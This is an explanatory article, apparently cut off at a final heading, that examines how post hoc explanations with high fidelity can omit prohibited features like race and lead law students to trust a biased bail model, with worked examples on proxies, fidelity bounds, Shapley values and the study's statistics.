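# Do explanations that show the right features make people trust a biased model? Evidence from user studies

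## What does it mean for an explanation to make a biased model look fair?

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students whether they would trust a machine-learning model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. About one in ten of those who saw the model itself said yes, compared with nearly nine in ten of those who instead saw one particular explanation of it.

In this field, an explanation is a simplified account of how a model reaches its predictions, made for people to read. Regulators now ask for these explanations. Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, read the European Union's data protection regulation as giving people a right to an explanation when a machine-learning system makes decisions about them. The US Food and Drug Administration wants the logic of diagnostic software to be transparent or explainable so that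 clinicians can review it. Regulators hope that people who read an explanation will notice if something is wrong with the model.

The bail result casts doubt on that hope, because the verdict on the model reversed even though the model stayed the same. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading when it leads users to make the wrong decision about whether to trust the model. They determined the correct decision by showing the model itself to other users and asking whether they trusted it. By this definition, an explanation that scared people away from a sound model would also be misleading. The worry here is mostly the opposite error, in which people accept a model they would have refused if they had seen the model itself.

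### Black boxes and three ways to explain them

A black box is a model whose inner workings the user does not see. Kaufman and colleagues note that many models, including deep neural networks, are so complex that experts struggle to understand how they work. Some models, called white-box or interpretable models, are simple enough to understand directly, but they often miss intricate interactions between features (individual inputs such as age or loan amount).

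Whether a model is a black box depends on what the user can see. The bail model was a short set of if-then rules, and it was a black box only to the students who were not shown them. Using rules made the comparison possible, because a law student can read a page of rules and judge the model, but could not do the same with the millions of weights in a neural network.

When users can't see the model, they depend on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces by approximating or probing the existing model. These explanations come in several formats. All the examples below are invented.

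A rule list for a bail model might look like this, where "risky" means the defendant is likely to flee or commit a new crime if released. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits the defendant.

- If the defendant has missed a court date before and has another case open: risky.
- If the charge is a misdemeanor and the defendant has no earlier arrests: not risky.
- If the defendant is under 25 and has no job: risky.
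- Anyone else: not risky.

A feature-importance chart gives each feature a score for how much it raised or lowered one prediction. The table below shows these scores for a single loan applicant, though most tools draw them as bars to the left and right of zero.

| Feature | This applicant | Push towards "will repay on time" |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Full-time | +0.9 |
| Occupation | Nurse | +0.4 |
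| Loan amount | $12,000 | −0.6 |
| State | Ohio | −0.2 |

The scores add up to +0.5, and a total above zero means the model predicts repayment on time. Logistic regression, a common kind of model, works entirely by this arithmetic. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant (zero in this example), and turns the total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For s = 0.5, the probability is about 62%. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) built the loan charts in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* from the model's weights in this way.

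For text, an explanation can highlight words. Suppose a model has to guess from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a teacher:

> Alex **publishes** on river ecology, supervises **doctoral** work and helps to run a *classroom* garden at the local *elementary* school.

Words in bold push the model towards "professor" and words in italics push it towards "teacher". *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) used two colors instead, with a stronger shade for words that had more influence.

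The rule list is a global explanation because it describes how the model behaves across all defendants. The loan chart and the highlighted biography are local explanations because each explains one prediction about one person. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, a local explanation suits a judge who will review every recommendation, while a global one suits someone who must approve a model before it starts making decisions without human review.

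A global summary may be too coarse to assess a particular decision. With local explanations, readers have to infer the general pattern from single cases, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, and the cases they see may not include the ones that matter. If a lending model marks down only applicants from one state, a reader who sees charts for ten applicants from other states will not learn about the bias.

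### Fidelity

A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so someone has to check that the two match. The standard check is fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the same output as the model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes it as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, but uses the black box's outputs in place of the true labels.

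In symbols, let B be the black box, E the explanation, and x a case drawn from the data. Then

L(E, B) = the probability that E(x) ≠ B(x)

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

L is the rate of disagreement. (Lakkaraju and Bastani allow other ways of scoring a mismatch, but this is the simplest and the one that matters here.)

Suppose the model labels 60 of 200 defendants risky and the other 140 not risky. The explanation's rules label 56 of the 60 risky, but also 2 of the 140. The model and the rules therefore disagree on 4 + 2 = 6 people, so L is 6/200 = 0.03 and fidelity is 97%.

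The 97% measures only how often the explanation matches the model's predictions, so it can be high even when those predictions are wrong. If half of the 60 "risky" people would in fact have come back to court without incident, the model is making serious mistakes, but fidelity is still 97% because copying an error counts as a match. The figure is also an average, which can hide differences between groups. If 20 of the 200 defendants belong to a minority group and all six disagreements fall among them, fidelity is 100% for the majority and 70% for the minority, but still 97% overall.

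Most important for the bail case, the formula compares only the outputs of E and B, not the features they use. An explanation can therefore score very well while its rules use different inputs from the model's. The definition doesn't guarantee that any bias in the black box will be visible in the explanation when the outputs match closely, but Lakkaraju and Bastani observe that explanation methods built around fidelity assume it will be.

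### Prohibited, desired and proxy features

Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people look for bias in an explanation by checking which features appear in it and which do not. They call a feature prohibited if users say the model must not use it, desired if users expect the model to use it, and ambivalent if users do not mind either way.

For bail, the law students put race and gender at the top of the prohibited features, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court at the top of the desired ones. These labels reflect the opinions of one group of users, and another group could label the features differently.

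In lending, the law already rules out some features. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules concerning extensions of credit* (2022) are part of a regulation that bars American lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law allows it. By contrast, most people would expect a lending model to use employment status and the size of the loan.

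A proxy feature is a permitted input that is correlated with a prohibited one and can stand in for it. Goyal and colleagues give three examples from lending: zip code for race, length of credit history for age, and university for gender. A feature can be a strong proxy at some values and a weak one at others. For example, a loan applicant who attended a women's college is almost certainly a woman, but the applicant's gender is unclear if the college was mixed.

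Some proxies are much less obvious than others. In the biographies that Schoeffer and colleagues used, "husband" and "wife" clearly indicate gender, but words like "dance" and "engineering" are also highly correlated with it, and few readers would flag them. A feature can also be both relevant and a proxy. For example, lenders have good reason to ask about length of credit history, but it is also a proxy for age.

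### Three things that "biased" can mean

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "biased model," and their results are hard to compare without separating those meanings.

In the bail study, the model counts as biased because it uses race and gender, which its intended users think it must not use. Anyone who can read the model can check this without knowing what happens to any defendant.

A model's outcomes can also be biased. One common measure is demographic parity, which means that groups receive favorable decisions at equal rates. Researchers often express it as a ratio of those rates. Goyal and colleagues used a lending model that predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men each participant saw, a ratio of about 0.67. They compared this ratio with the "80% rule" from American anti-discrimination law, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse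 impact.

Schoeffer and colleagues also look at outcomes, but they compare error rates rather than rates of favorable decisions. In a made-up example, a model that mislabels 30% of women professors as teachers but only 10% of men professors has a disparity of 20 percentage points. The choice of definition matters because a model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

In the remaining sense, a biased model is one that makes systematic errors on some kind of case, whether or not anyone regards the feature involved as off limits. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a diagnostic model that researchers deliberately trained to give a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Doctors should take age into account, but this model gives a high likelihood on the basis of age alone, so it makes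 predictable errors for patients in that age group.

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude from earlier research that keeping sensitive information out of a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair decisions. A lending model with no gender column may still turn down more women based on the college they attended. A model that does use gender or race may treat a disadvantaged group better than one that does not, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases of this.

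A recent change in American credit law widened the difference between the input and outcome meanings. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit opportunity. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that the underlying Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice because of its unequal results. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It also tightened the restrictions on inputs by barring lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as the common characteristic in special credit programs. On the Bureau's reading, the ratio of 0.67 would not by itself make a lender liable under the Act, but a gender column in the model still could.

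An explanation that leaves out race makes a biased model look fair in the sense that the model appears not to use race as an input. The explanation doesn't show how many people in each group the model would keep in jail or how often it would be wrong about them, but a reader may well be reassured about those too.

### Stated trust, perceived fairness and reliance

Researchers also differ in what they measure in users. The bail figures measure stated trust, which is what users say about a model when asked. The students answered yes or no to whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it", but none of them had to decide about an actual defendant with the model's help. Other studies use a scale. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate from 1 to 6 how much they would trust a model to approve or deny a loan for them.

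Perceived fairness is a narrower judgment than trust, since a person can think a model is fair and still not trust it, perhaps because it seems inaccurate. Goyal and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the model "was fair across different genders", which concerns how the model treats groups. Schoeffer and colleagues averaged three ratings, including one for the statement that "the AI's procedures are free of bias", which concerns how the model works. So two studies can both report "perceived fairness" but have asked about different senses of bias.

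Reliance is a measure of behavior, namely how often users follow a model's recommendations when they make decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the experimental literature, distinguishes reliance from trust because workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow a machine's recommendations. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and add that someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it. Many studies, however, have treated reliance as trust expressed through behavior.

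Researchers measure reliance by showing people a series of cases, each with a recommendation, and counting how often they follow or override it. Schoeffer and colleagues used 14 biographies, eight with a correct recommendation and six with a wrong one. If two participants each followed 11 of the 14 recommendations, both would have a reliance of 79%.

| | Correct recommendations followed (of 8) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 6) | Final answers right (of 14) |
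|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Participant B | 7 | 4 | 9 |

A gets 11 cases right by following eight correct recommendations and overriding three wrong ones, while B gets nine right. Their overall rates of reliance don't distinguish them; we need to know which recommendations each person followed. Researchers therefore speak of appropriate reliance when people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Similarly, trust is warranted when it depends on properties the model really has, and we can't tell from a law student's yes or no whether their stated trust is warranted.

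## How can an explanation match a model's predictions and leave out the features it uses?

Fidelity measures only how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's. If two features nearly always go together in the data, an explanation can use one where the model uses the other, and its fidelity will hardly drop.

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Its model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. The applicants live in two zip codes, north and south, with most of group A in one and most of group B in the other.

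| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (model approves) | 48 | 2 |
| Group B (model refuses) | 3 | 47 |

Suppose someone explains the model with the rule "approve people in the north and refuse people in the south," which doesn't mention group. The rule matches the model for the 48 people in group A who live in the north and the 47 in group B who live in the south. It therefore matches on 95 of the 100 people, a fidelity of 95%.

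A reader could learn only from the other five applicants that the model decides by group and not by location. Those applicants appear in the fidelity figure as a 5% error rate, which looks like the normal error from replacing a complicated model with a short rule.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warned that an explanation can perform almost identically to a black box and still "use completely different features." Her example is re-arrest prediction, where most models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a rule that predicts re-arrest from race could match such a model fairly well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS, a proprietary risk score in the American justice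 system, with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Correlation can also let an explanation leave out a prohibited feature that the model does use.

The 95% match also depends on where the applicants live. If we test the zip code rule on made-up applicants, keeping the same totals but assigning group and zip code independently, the rule matches the model only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But such a test may include absurd cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

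### One model, several faithful accounts

A model can have more than two such accounts. If the school an applicant attended matched their group in 93 of the 100 cases, a rule about schools would have 93% fidelity. Statisticians know a similar problem as the Rashomon effect, in which several models with different forms predict equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the effect to Breiman. A post hoc explanation is often a model too, but it predicts the black box's outputs instead of real outcomes, so we should expect that several different explanations can match those outputs equally well.

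Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily show which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of that network could each compute XOR alone without error, and a single part could be validly interpreted as several different sequences of logic gates. In a stricter test, the researchers changed an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. More than one algorithm passed perfectly. These are toy networks, but larger ones have far more parts to choose from, so it would be surprising if each had only one explanation.

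Researchers who can't inspect a commercial language model sometimes study an open one in its place. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They gave eleven models the same true-or-false questions about short texts and recorded how strongly each model favored one answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time from the texts and recorded how much that preference shifted.

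For each pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that can be predicted from the other's with a straight-line fit. The median was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, so the models agreed more about the answer than about which sentences mattered. Part of that gap is an artifact, because two models that usually find the correct answer will agree for that reason alone. The gap narrowed when the researchers controlled for the correct answer, and it reversed for questions that both models got right.

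Comparing outputs nevertheless remains a common test of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 references for it.

### The user as a function

Lakkaraju and Bastani turned the correlation argument into a theory of when an explanation will mislead. They treat the user as a function that takes in an explanation and returns trust (1) or no trust (0). For a black box B with explanation E, write

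U(E) = 1 if a user who sees E trusts B, and 0 otherwise

C(B) = 1 if B really is trustworthy, and 0 otherwise

E is misleading if U(E) ≠ C(B).

Researchers can find U only by asking people. To predict U, Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people check which features appear. They call an explanation or a model acceptable if the desired features appear in it and the prohibited ones do not. They predict that users will trust B if the explanation is acceptable and its error L(E, B) is at most some tolerance t. A user with t = 0.05, for example, wants a fidelity of at least 95%. They also predict that people who see the model itself will trust it only if it is acceptable.

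When those two predictions differ, the explanation is "potentially misleading." Both theorems below concern potentially misleading explanations, so they show what follows if people judge by feature lists. Only an experiment can show whether people do. The assumption that they do also excludes a user who reads the zip code rule, knows where the two groups live, and becomes suspicious.

### A perfect match with the wrong feature

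Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof is a single example with two features, x1, which users desire, and x2, which they prohibit. Draw x1 from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve centered on zero) and let x2 always equal x1. Then define

B(x1, x2) = 1 if x2 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x1, x2) = 1 if x1 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

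If x1 is 0.7, then x2 is also 0.7 and both functions return 1. If x1 is −0.3, both return 0. Their outputs always match, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is 100%. But B uses only the prohibited feature and E uses only the desired one, so the theory predicts that users would reject B if they saw B itself and trust B if they saw E.

E and B are different functions, since B returns 0 and E returns 1 for x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, but the data never contain that pair. The theorem is therefore consistent with Rudin's claim that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model. She means fidelity to what the model computes, whereas the theorem concerns outputs on the cases that occur.

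A small change in the data can make E and B disagree. If x2 falls by 0.5 for everyone while x1 stays the same, they disagree whenever x1 is between 0 and 0.5, which is about 19% of cases. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) proposes choosing explanations that still match the model after shifts like this, and E would do badly by that standard.

### A near match

Real features seldom agree perfectly, so the more useful result is Theorem 3.2, which covers features that nearly agree. Besides B, it involves four models:

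- E is the readable explanation that matches B best, whatever features it uses.
- B+ is the best acceptable black box. It can be as complicated as necessary, but it can't use prohibited features.
- E′ is the readable explanation that matches B+ best, whatever features it uses.
- E+ is the acceptable readable explanation that matches B+ best.

Two quantities measure what the restrictions cost:

e_R = L(B+, B)

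e_A = L(E+, B+) − L(E′, B+)

In words, e_R is how often the outputs differ between the original model and the best model that keeps to the rules about features. The other term, e_A, is the extra error from making the explanation of B+ keep to those rules too. The theorem states that if B is untrustworthy and

L(E, B) + 2e_R + e_A ≤ t

then E+ is potentially misleading.

Lakkaraju and Bastani print e_A with its terms reversed, as L(E′, B+) − L(E+, B+), and state that it is at least zero. If L is an error, that can't be right, because E′ is the best of all the readable explanations and E+ is the best of only some of them, so E′ can't have the larger error. Their proof contains the same reversal. Its last line gives the bound on the error of E+ that the theorem needs, but the steps before it give a bound on the error of E. Both problems disappear if L stands for fidelity in those lines, so this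 looks like a slip in notation, and the theorem holds.

The derivation with the gap the right way round needs only the triangle inequality. For any three models F, G and H,

L(F, H) ≤ L(F, G) + L(G, H)

This holds because if F and H give different outputs for a case, G can't agree with both of them. Every disagreement between F and H is therefore also a disagreement between F and G or between G and H. The bound then takes four steps:

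1. L(E+, B) ≤ L(E+, B+) + e_R, by the triangle inequality.
2. L(E+, B+) = L(E′, B+) + e_A, by the definition of e_A.
3. L(E′, B+) ≤ L(E, B+), because E′ is the best match for B+ and E can't beat it.
4. L(E, B+) ≤ L(E, B) + e_R, by the triangle inequality again.

Substituting each line into the one before gives

L(E+, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2e_R + e_A

The restriction error e_R counts twice because the argument goes from B to B+ and back. If the best explanation disagrees with the model in 2% of cases, e_R is 3% and e_A is 1%, then the acceptable explanation disagrees in at most 2 + 6 + 1 = 9% of cases, so its fidelity is at least 91%. According to the theory, any user who is satisfied with that will trust a model they would have rejected if they had seen the model itself.

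The bound is conservative. In the lending example, suppose users object to the group feature and don't insist on seeing any particular feature. The best explanation is the group rule itself, which has no error. The zip code rule is both B+ and E+, so e_R is 5% and e_A is zero. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 10%, but the actual error is 5%. A user who wants 95% fidelity falls outside the theorem's condition but would still accept the zip code rule.

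### When leaving out the feature costs fidelity

The argument fails if the permitted features don't predict the prohibited feature well. If zip code agreed with group in only 60 of the 100 cases and no other feature did better, the zip code rule would have 60% fidelity, and anyone who checked that figure would reject the rule. An explanation of that model would have to include group to match its predictions closely.

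Other features can reconstruct a prohibited one much better in some cases than in others. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured this in several datasets common in fairness research. They trained a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

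| Dataset | What models predict from it | Protected attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Disease on chest X-rays | Gender | 0.998 |
| Crime | Violent crime rate | Race | 0.98 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 0.93 |
| German | Credit risk | Age | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables | Employment | Race | 0.68 |

If a model decided purely by gender in the Adult data, an explanation could probably leave out gender and still match the model's predictions almost as well. It would be much harder to do this without race for a model that decided purely by race in the COMPAS data.

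People have to be able to read the explanation, so a high AUC isn't enough. A classifier might need 30 features to reconstruct gender, too many to fit in a page of rules. In the theorem's terms, e_R would be small but e_A would be large. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect e_A to be small, reasoning that an explanation of B+ shouldn't need features that B+ doesn't use. Rudin's race rule suggests otherwise, since naming race may be the shortest way to summarize a model that uses many features correlated with race.

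A low AUC doesn't prevent an explanation from leaving out a prohibited feature and still matching most of the model's predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani treat a small e_R as a sign that other features can reconstruct the prohibited one, but e_R will also be small if the prohibited feature rarely changes the output. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone below a certain income and also refuses people from group B whose income is just above it. If those group B applicants are 4 of every 100, an explanation that mentions only income has 96% fidelity, even if nothing else in the data predicts group. It is wrong only about the four applicants who were refused because of their group.

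In the bail study, the explanation that left out race and gender matched the model in 98.2% of test cases, compared with 98.9% for one that included them. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the match came from proxies and how much came from defendants whose result didn't depend on race or gender.

### How an ordinary method can choose the proxy

Several studies covered in Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, have demonstrated that people can deliberately manipulate explanations to hide discrimination. But a proxy can also end up in an explanation unintentionally. Lakkaraju and Bastani built their misleading explanations deliberately, and they also warn that existing techniques could mislead people.

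Most simply, an explanation can leave out group because the data used for it have no column for group. Small samples can have a similar effect. If a method uses only 20 applicants from a large population like the lender's, the chance that zip code and group agree for all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. When they do, the two rules tie at 100% fidelity, and the choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the columns.

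Feature-importance charts can also assign importance to a proxy that the model does not use. Many of these charts show Shapley values, which are calculated by revealing an applicant's features one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the expected output, and averaging those changes over every possible order. In Popoola and Sheppard's version, the expected output is the model's average output for people in the data who share the features revealed so far.

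Suppose an applicant from group A lives in the north. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the expected output is 0.5 before we know anything about this person.

| | Credit to group | Credit to zip code |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal group first | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reveal zip code first | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.22 |

If we reveal zip code first, the expected output rises to 0.94, because the model approves 48 of the 51 people in the north. Revealing group next adds only the remaining 0.06. Zip code ends up with 44% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

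Another version, called interventional, ignores the correlations between inputs. It would give group the full 0.5 and zip code nothing. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes this version as staying "true to the model." But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that the version in the table, called observational, recovered more of the truly relevant features when the goal was scientific discovery and the model used few inputs.

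For someone checking whether a lender uses a prohibited feature, though, the observational version can be seriously misleading. If group alone decided the outcome, but the data also contained ten proxies as good as zip code, each wrong about different applicants, group would typically receive only about a tenth of the credit. That is barely more than each proxy would receive, so a reader would see eleven bars of similar length.

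## What happened when law students judged a biased bail model by its explanation?

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people judge a model by its features, as the theorems assume. They built a bail model that law students would probably object to, explained it in three ways, and asked the students whether they would deploy it. They released the study as a preprint in 2019 and published it in 2020 with the same figures.

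American police arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after each arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail for a trial that may be months away. By law, the judge should release only defendants who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime, so the decision depends on a prediction.

### Choosing the features

The participants were 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew in depth how bail decisions are made, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity. Twenty-seven were men and 20 were women; 25 were White, 15 Asian, five African American and two Hispanic. Lakkaraju and Bastani call them domain experts, which seems to overstate their expertise.

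The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom courts in several American states released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each defendant had 37 features, including age, race, gender, personal circumstances such as marriage and rent, details of the current charge, and past criminal record. A defendant counted as risky if they fled or committed a new crime. Because the data included only released defendants, it doesn't show what those kept in jail would have done.

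Each student went through all 37 features and marked which were relevant to predicting risk (desired) and which a model should leave out (prohibited). Race and gender got the most votes as prohibited features, and earlier jail time and failures to appear got the most as desired ones. These four got far more votes than the rest, so Lakkaraju and Bastani used only them in the experiment.

Asking first meant the researchers didn't have to guess what these students would object to, but it may also have primed the students. Someone who has just told a researcher that race has no place in a bail decision may look for race when the same researcher shows them a set of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how much time passed between the two phases.

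### Building a model to object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani built both the model and its explanations with a modified version of MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that summarizes a black-box model as two levels of if-then rules. The outer rules divide defendants into groups, such as people charged with a felony, and the inner rules make predictions within each group.

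MUSE first collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. It then searches for the set of rules R with the highest score on

λ1 f1(R) + λ2 f2(R) + λ3 f3(R) + λ4 f4(R) + λ5 f5(R)

The first four terms reward rules that have few conditions, overlap little and cover most defendants, and the fifth rewards fidelity. The weights λ set how much each term counts, and separate limits keep the rules few and short.

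Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every candidate condition that mentioned a prohibited feature, so no such feature could appear in the rules. They also added a sixth term, λ6 f6(R), where f6 counts how many of the desired features appear in the rules. The search then finds the most faithful and readable rules it can within those restrictions.

The same tool can build a model if it learns from what defendants actually did instead of from another model's outputs. For the bail model, Lakkaraju and Bastani included race and gender and left out previous jail time and failures to appear, the opposite of what the students wanted. The model correctly classified 83.28% of the defendants in a test set it had not learned from. They don't report what share of defendants were risky, so we can't tell how much better this is than predicting "not risky" for everyone.

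In plain English, the model's rules were as follows.

If the defendant is not African American:

- an earlier felony and an "active" crime status: risky
- no earlier convictions: not risky

If the defendant is African American:

- a man who does not pay rent: risky
- no partner at home and no college education: risky
- aged 35 or over with children: not risky
- wages of at least $70,000: not risky

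Anyone whom none of these rules covers: not risky.

These rules are plainly biased. Suppose a 25-year-old woman has no children, no partner at home, no college education and a low wage, and the police have arrested her for the first time, for a misdemeanor. The model labels her risky if she is African American and not risky if she isn't. None of the rules for African American defendants uses a criminal record. Few law students are likely to have approved of this model after reading its rules.

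### The three explanations

Each explanation was a set of rules like the model's own, but with a different choice of features. Lakkaraju and Bastani numbered the explanations, but this section uses descriptive names because they are easier to follow.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail time and failures to appear | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% |
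| Bare explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% |
| Full explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% |
| Flattering explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% |

The flattering explanation first sorts defendants by their current charge and number of earlier arrests. A defendant charged with a felony who has at least one earlier arrest counts as risky if they have missed a court date before. A defendant charged with a misdemeanor who has more than one earlier arrest counts as risky if they have been in jail. Other rules use children, marriage, home ownership, college and age. Anyone not covered by these rules counts as not risky.

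By these rules, the 25-year-old woman is not risky whatever her race. If she is African American, the explanation is wrong about how the model would classify her. The test set was a quarter of the data, or about 8,000 defendants, so with a fidelity of 98.2%, the model and the explanation can have disagreed about only 144 or so. That is surprisingly few for two sets of rules that look so different, and Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how many defendants each rule covered.

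The high fidelity may also be partly due to the choice of model, since a short set of rules should be easier than a neural network to imitate with another set of rules. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* reports that on similar bail data, with a five-layer neural network as the black box, MUSE's fidelity was 75% on defendants from the state it had learned from and 59% on defendants from another state. A user who insisted on 95% fidelity would have rejected those explanations, whatever features they mentioned.

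### What the students answered

Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment, which was online and had no time limit. The other six tried a version in which they could query the model. In the main experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani randomly assigned each student to see either the model or one of the explanations, along with its fidelity. They told the students beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, meaning that the rules tracked the model's outputs but didn't necessarily show what produced them.

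The question described the rules as an explanation, made by "state-of-the-art ML", of a black box designed to assist judges. The students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it based on this explanation, then gave their reasons in their own words. Given the question's wording, even the students who saw the model itself seem to have read it as an explanation with 100% fidelity.

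The four groups fit into a two-by-two table, which shows the percentage who said yes.

| | Desired features left out | Desired features included |
|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender included** | 9.1% (the model itself) | 10% (full explanation) |
| **Race and gender left out** | 70% (bare explanation) | 88% (flattering explanation) |

Leaving out race and gender raised trust by about 61 percentage points when the desired features were also missing and by 78 points when they were shown. Including the desired features raised trust by less than one point when race and gender were shown and by 18 points when they were not.

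Trust was about 79 points higher when the students saw the flattering explanation than when they saw the model itself. How much of that difference came from leaving out race and gender depends on which change we count first, as it did with the Shapley values for zip code. Leaving them out accounts for 61 points if we count it first, and 78 if we count adding the desired features first. The average is about 69 points, or 88% of the difference.

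According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, the students' written reasons also suggested that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. But they don't quote any answers or say how many students mentioned each feature.

The results fit the researchers' theory of the user less well than the paper suggests. The theory correctly predicts the majority verdict in three of the four groups. However, it holds that users trust a model only if the explanation shows the desired features, so it predicts that students who saw the bare explanation would refuse the model, but 70% of them accepted it. A simpler rule fits all four groups: most students refused the model if they saw race and gender in the explanation and accepted it if they didn't.

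The warning about correlation didn't stop students from trusting the model. It may have made some of them more cautious, but every group got the warning, so there is no way to tell. The warning was also rather abstract, and a student could easily hear that an explanation is "correlational" without realizing that the model might be using race.

### How firm are the numbers?

Lakkaraju and Bastani give only percentages, without group sizes or significance tests. The 41 students were split into four groups, so each must have had about ten, and the percentages allow a closer guess. In groups this small, 9.1% is one student in 11, 10% is one in ten, and 70% is seven in ten. The 88% is probably eight in nine (88.9%), because that is 9.8 times one in 11, which matches the ratio they report.

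Those groups add up to 40 students, not 41. No set of whole numbers matches all four percentages and totals 41, so perhaps one student didn't answer or one percentage is slightly off. The calculations below use inferred counts of 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. Moving one student between groups would not change the overall pattern.

Fisher's exact test is designed for tables this small. One of the ten students shown the full explanation trusted it, compared with seven of the ten shown the bare explanation. If the choice of explanation made no difference, the same eight students would have trusted either one. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 students see the full explanation, and only 1,826 of them, about 1%, put one or none of those eight in that group. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this share. The p-value, which is the chance of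 a gap at least this large if the explanation made no difference, is about 0.02.

The same test gives these results for each pair that is worth comparing.

| Groups compared | Students who said yes | p |
|---|---|---|
| Full and bare explanations | 1 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 0.02 |
| Model itself and bare explanation | 1 of 11 and 7 of 10 | 0.008 |
| Full and flattering explanations | 1 of 10 and 8 of 9 | 0.001 |
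| Bare and flattering explanations | 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 | 0.58 |
| Model itself and full explanation | 1 of 11 and 1 of 10 | 1.00 |

Comparing the full and bare explanations is a demanding test, because only the full one had the desired features. Students still trusted the model far more often after reading the bare one. With the groups combined, two of the 21 students who saw race and gender in the explanation trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't. The sample is small, but a gap that large would happen by chance only about once in 70,000 experiments.

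The evidence about the desired features is much weaker. If they made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 70% and 88% would still occur by chance more than half the time. The data don't rule out an effect, though, because with groups this small they are compatible with anything from a fall in trust of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 50. The researchers would have needed roughly 80 students in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 88%.

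Lakkaraju and Bastani write that students who saw the flattering explanation "appear" to trust the model more often than students who saw the bare one, most likely because of the desired features. A safer conclusion is that the experiment was too small to tell. It doesn't support the idea that a company could win people's trust just by adding desired features, since the full explanation contained both of them and nine of the ten students who read it still refused to trust the model.

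### "9.8 times"

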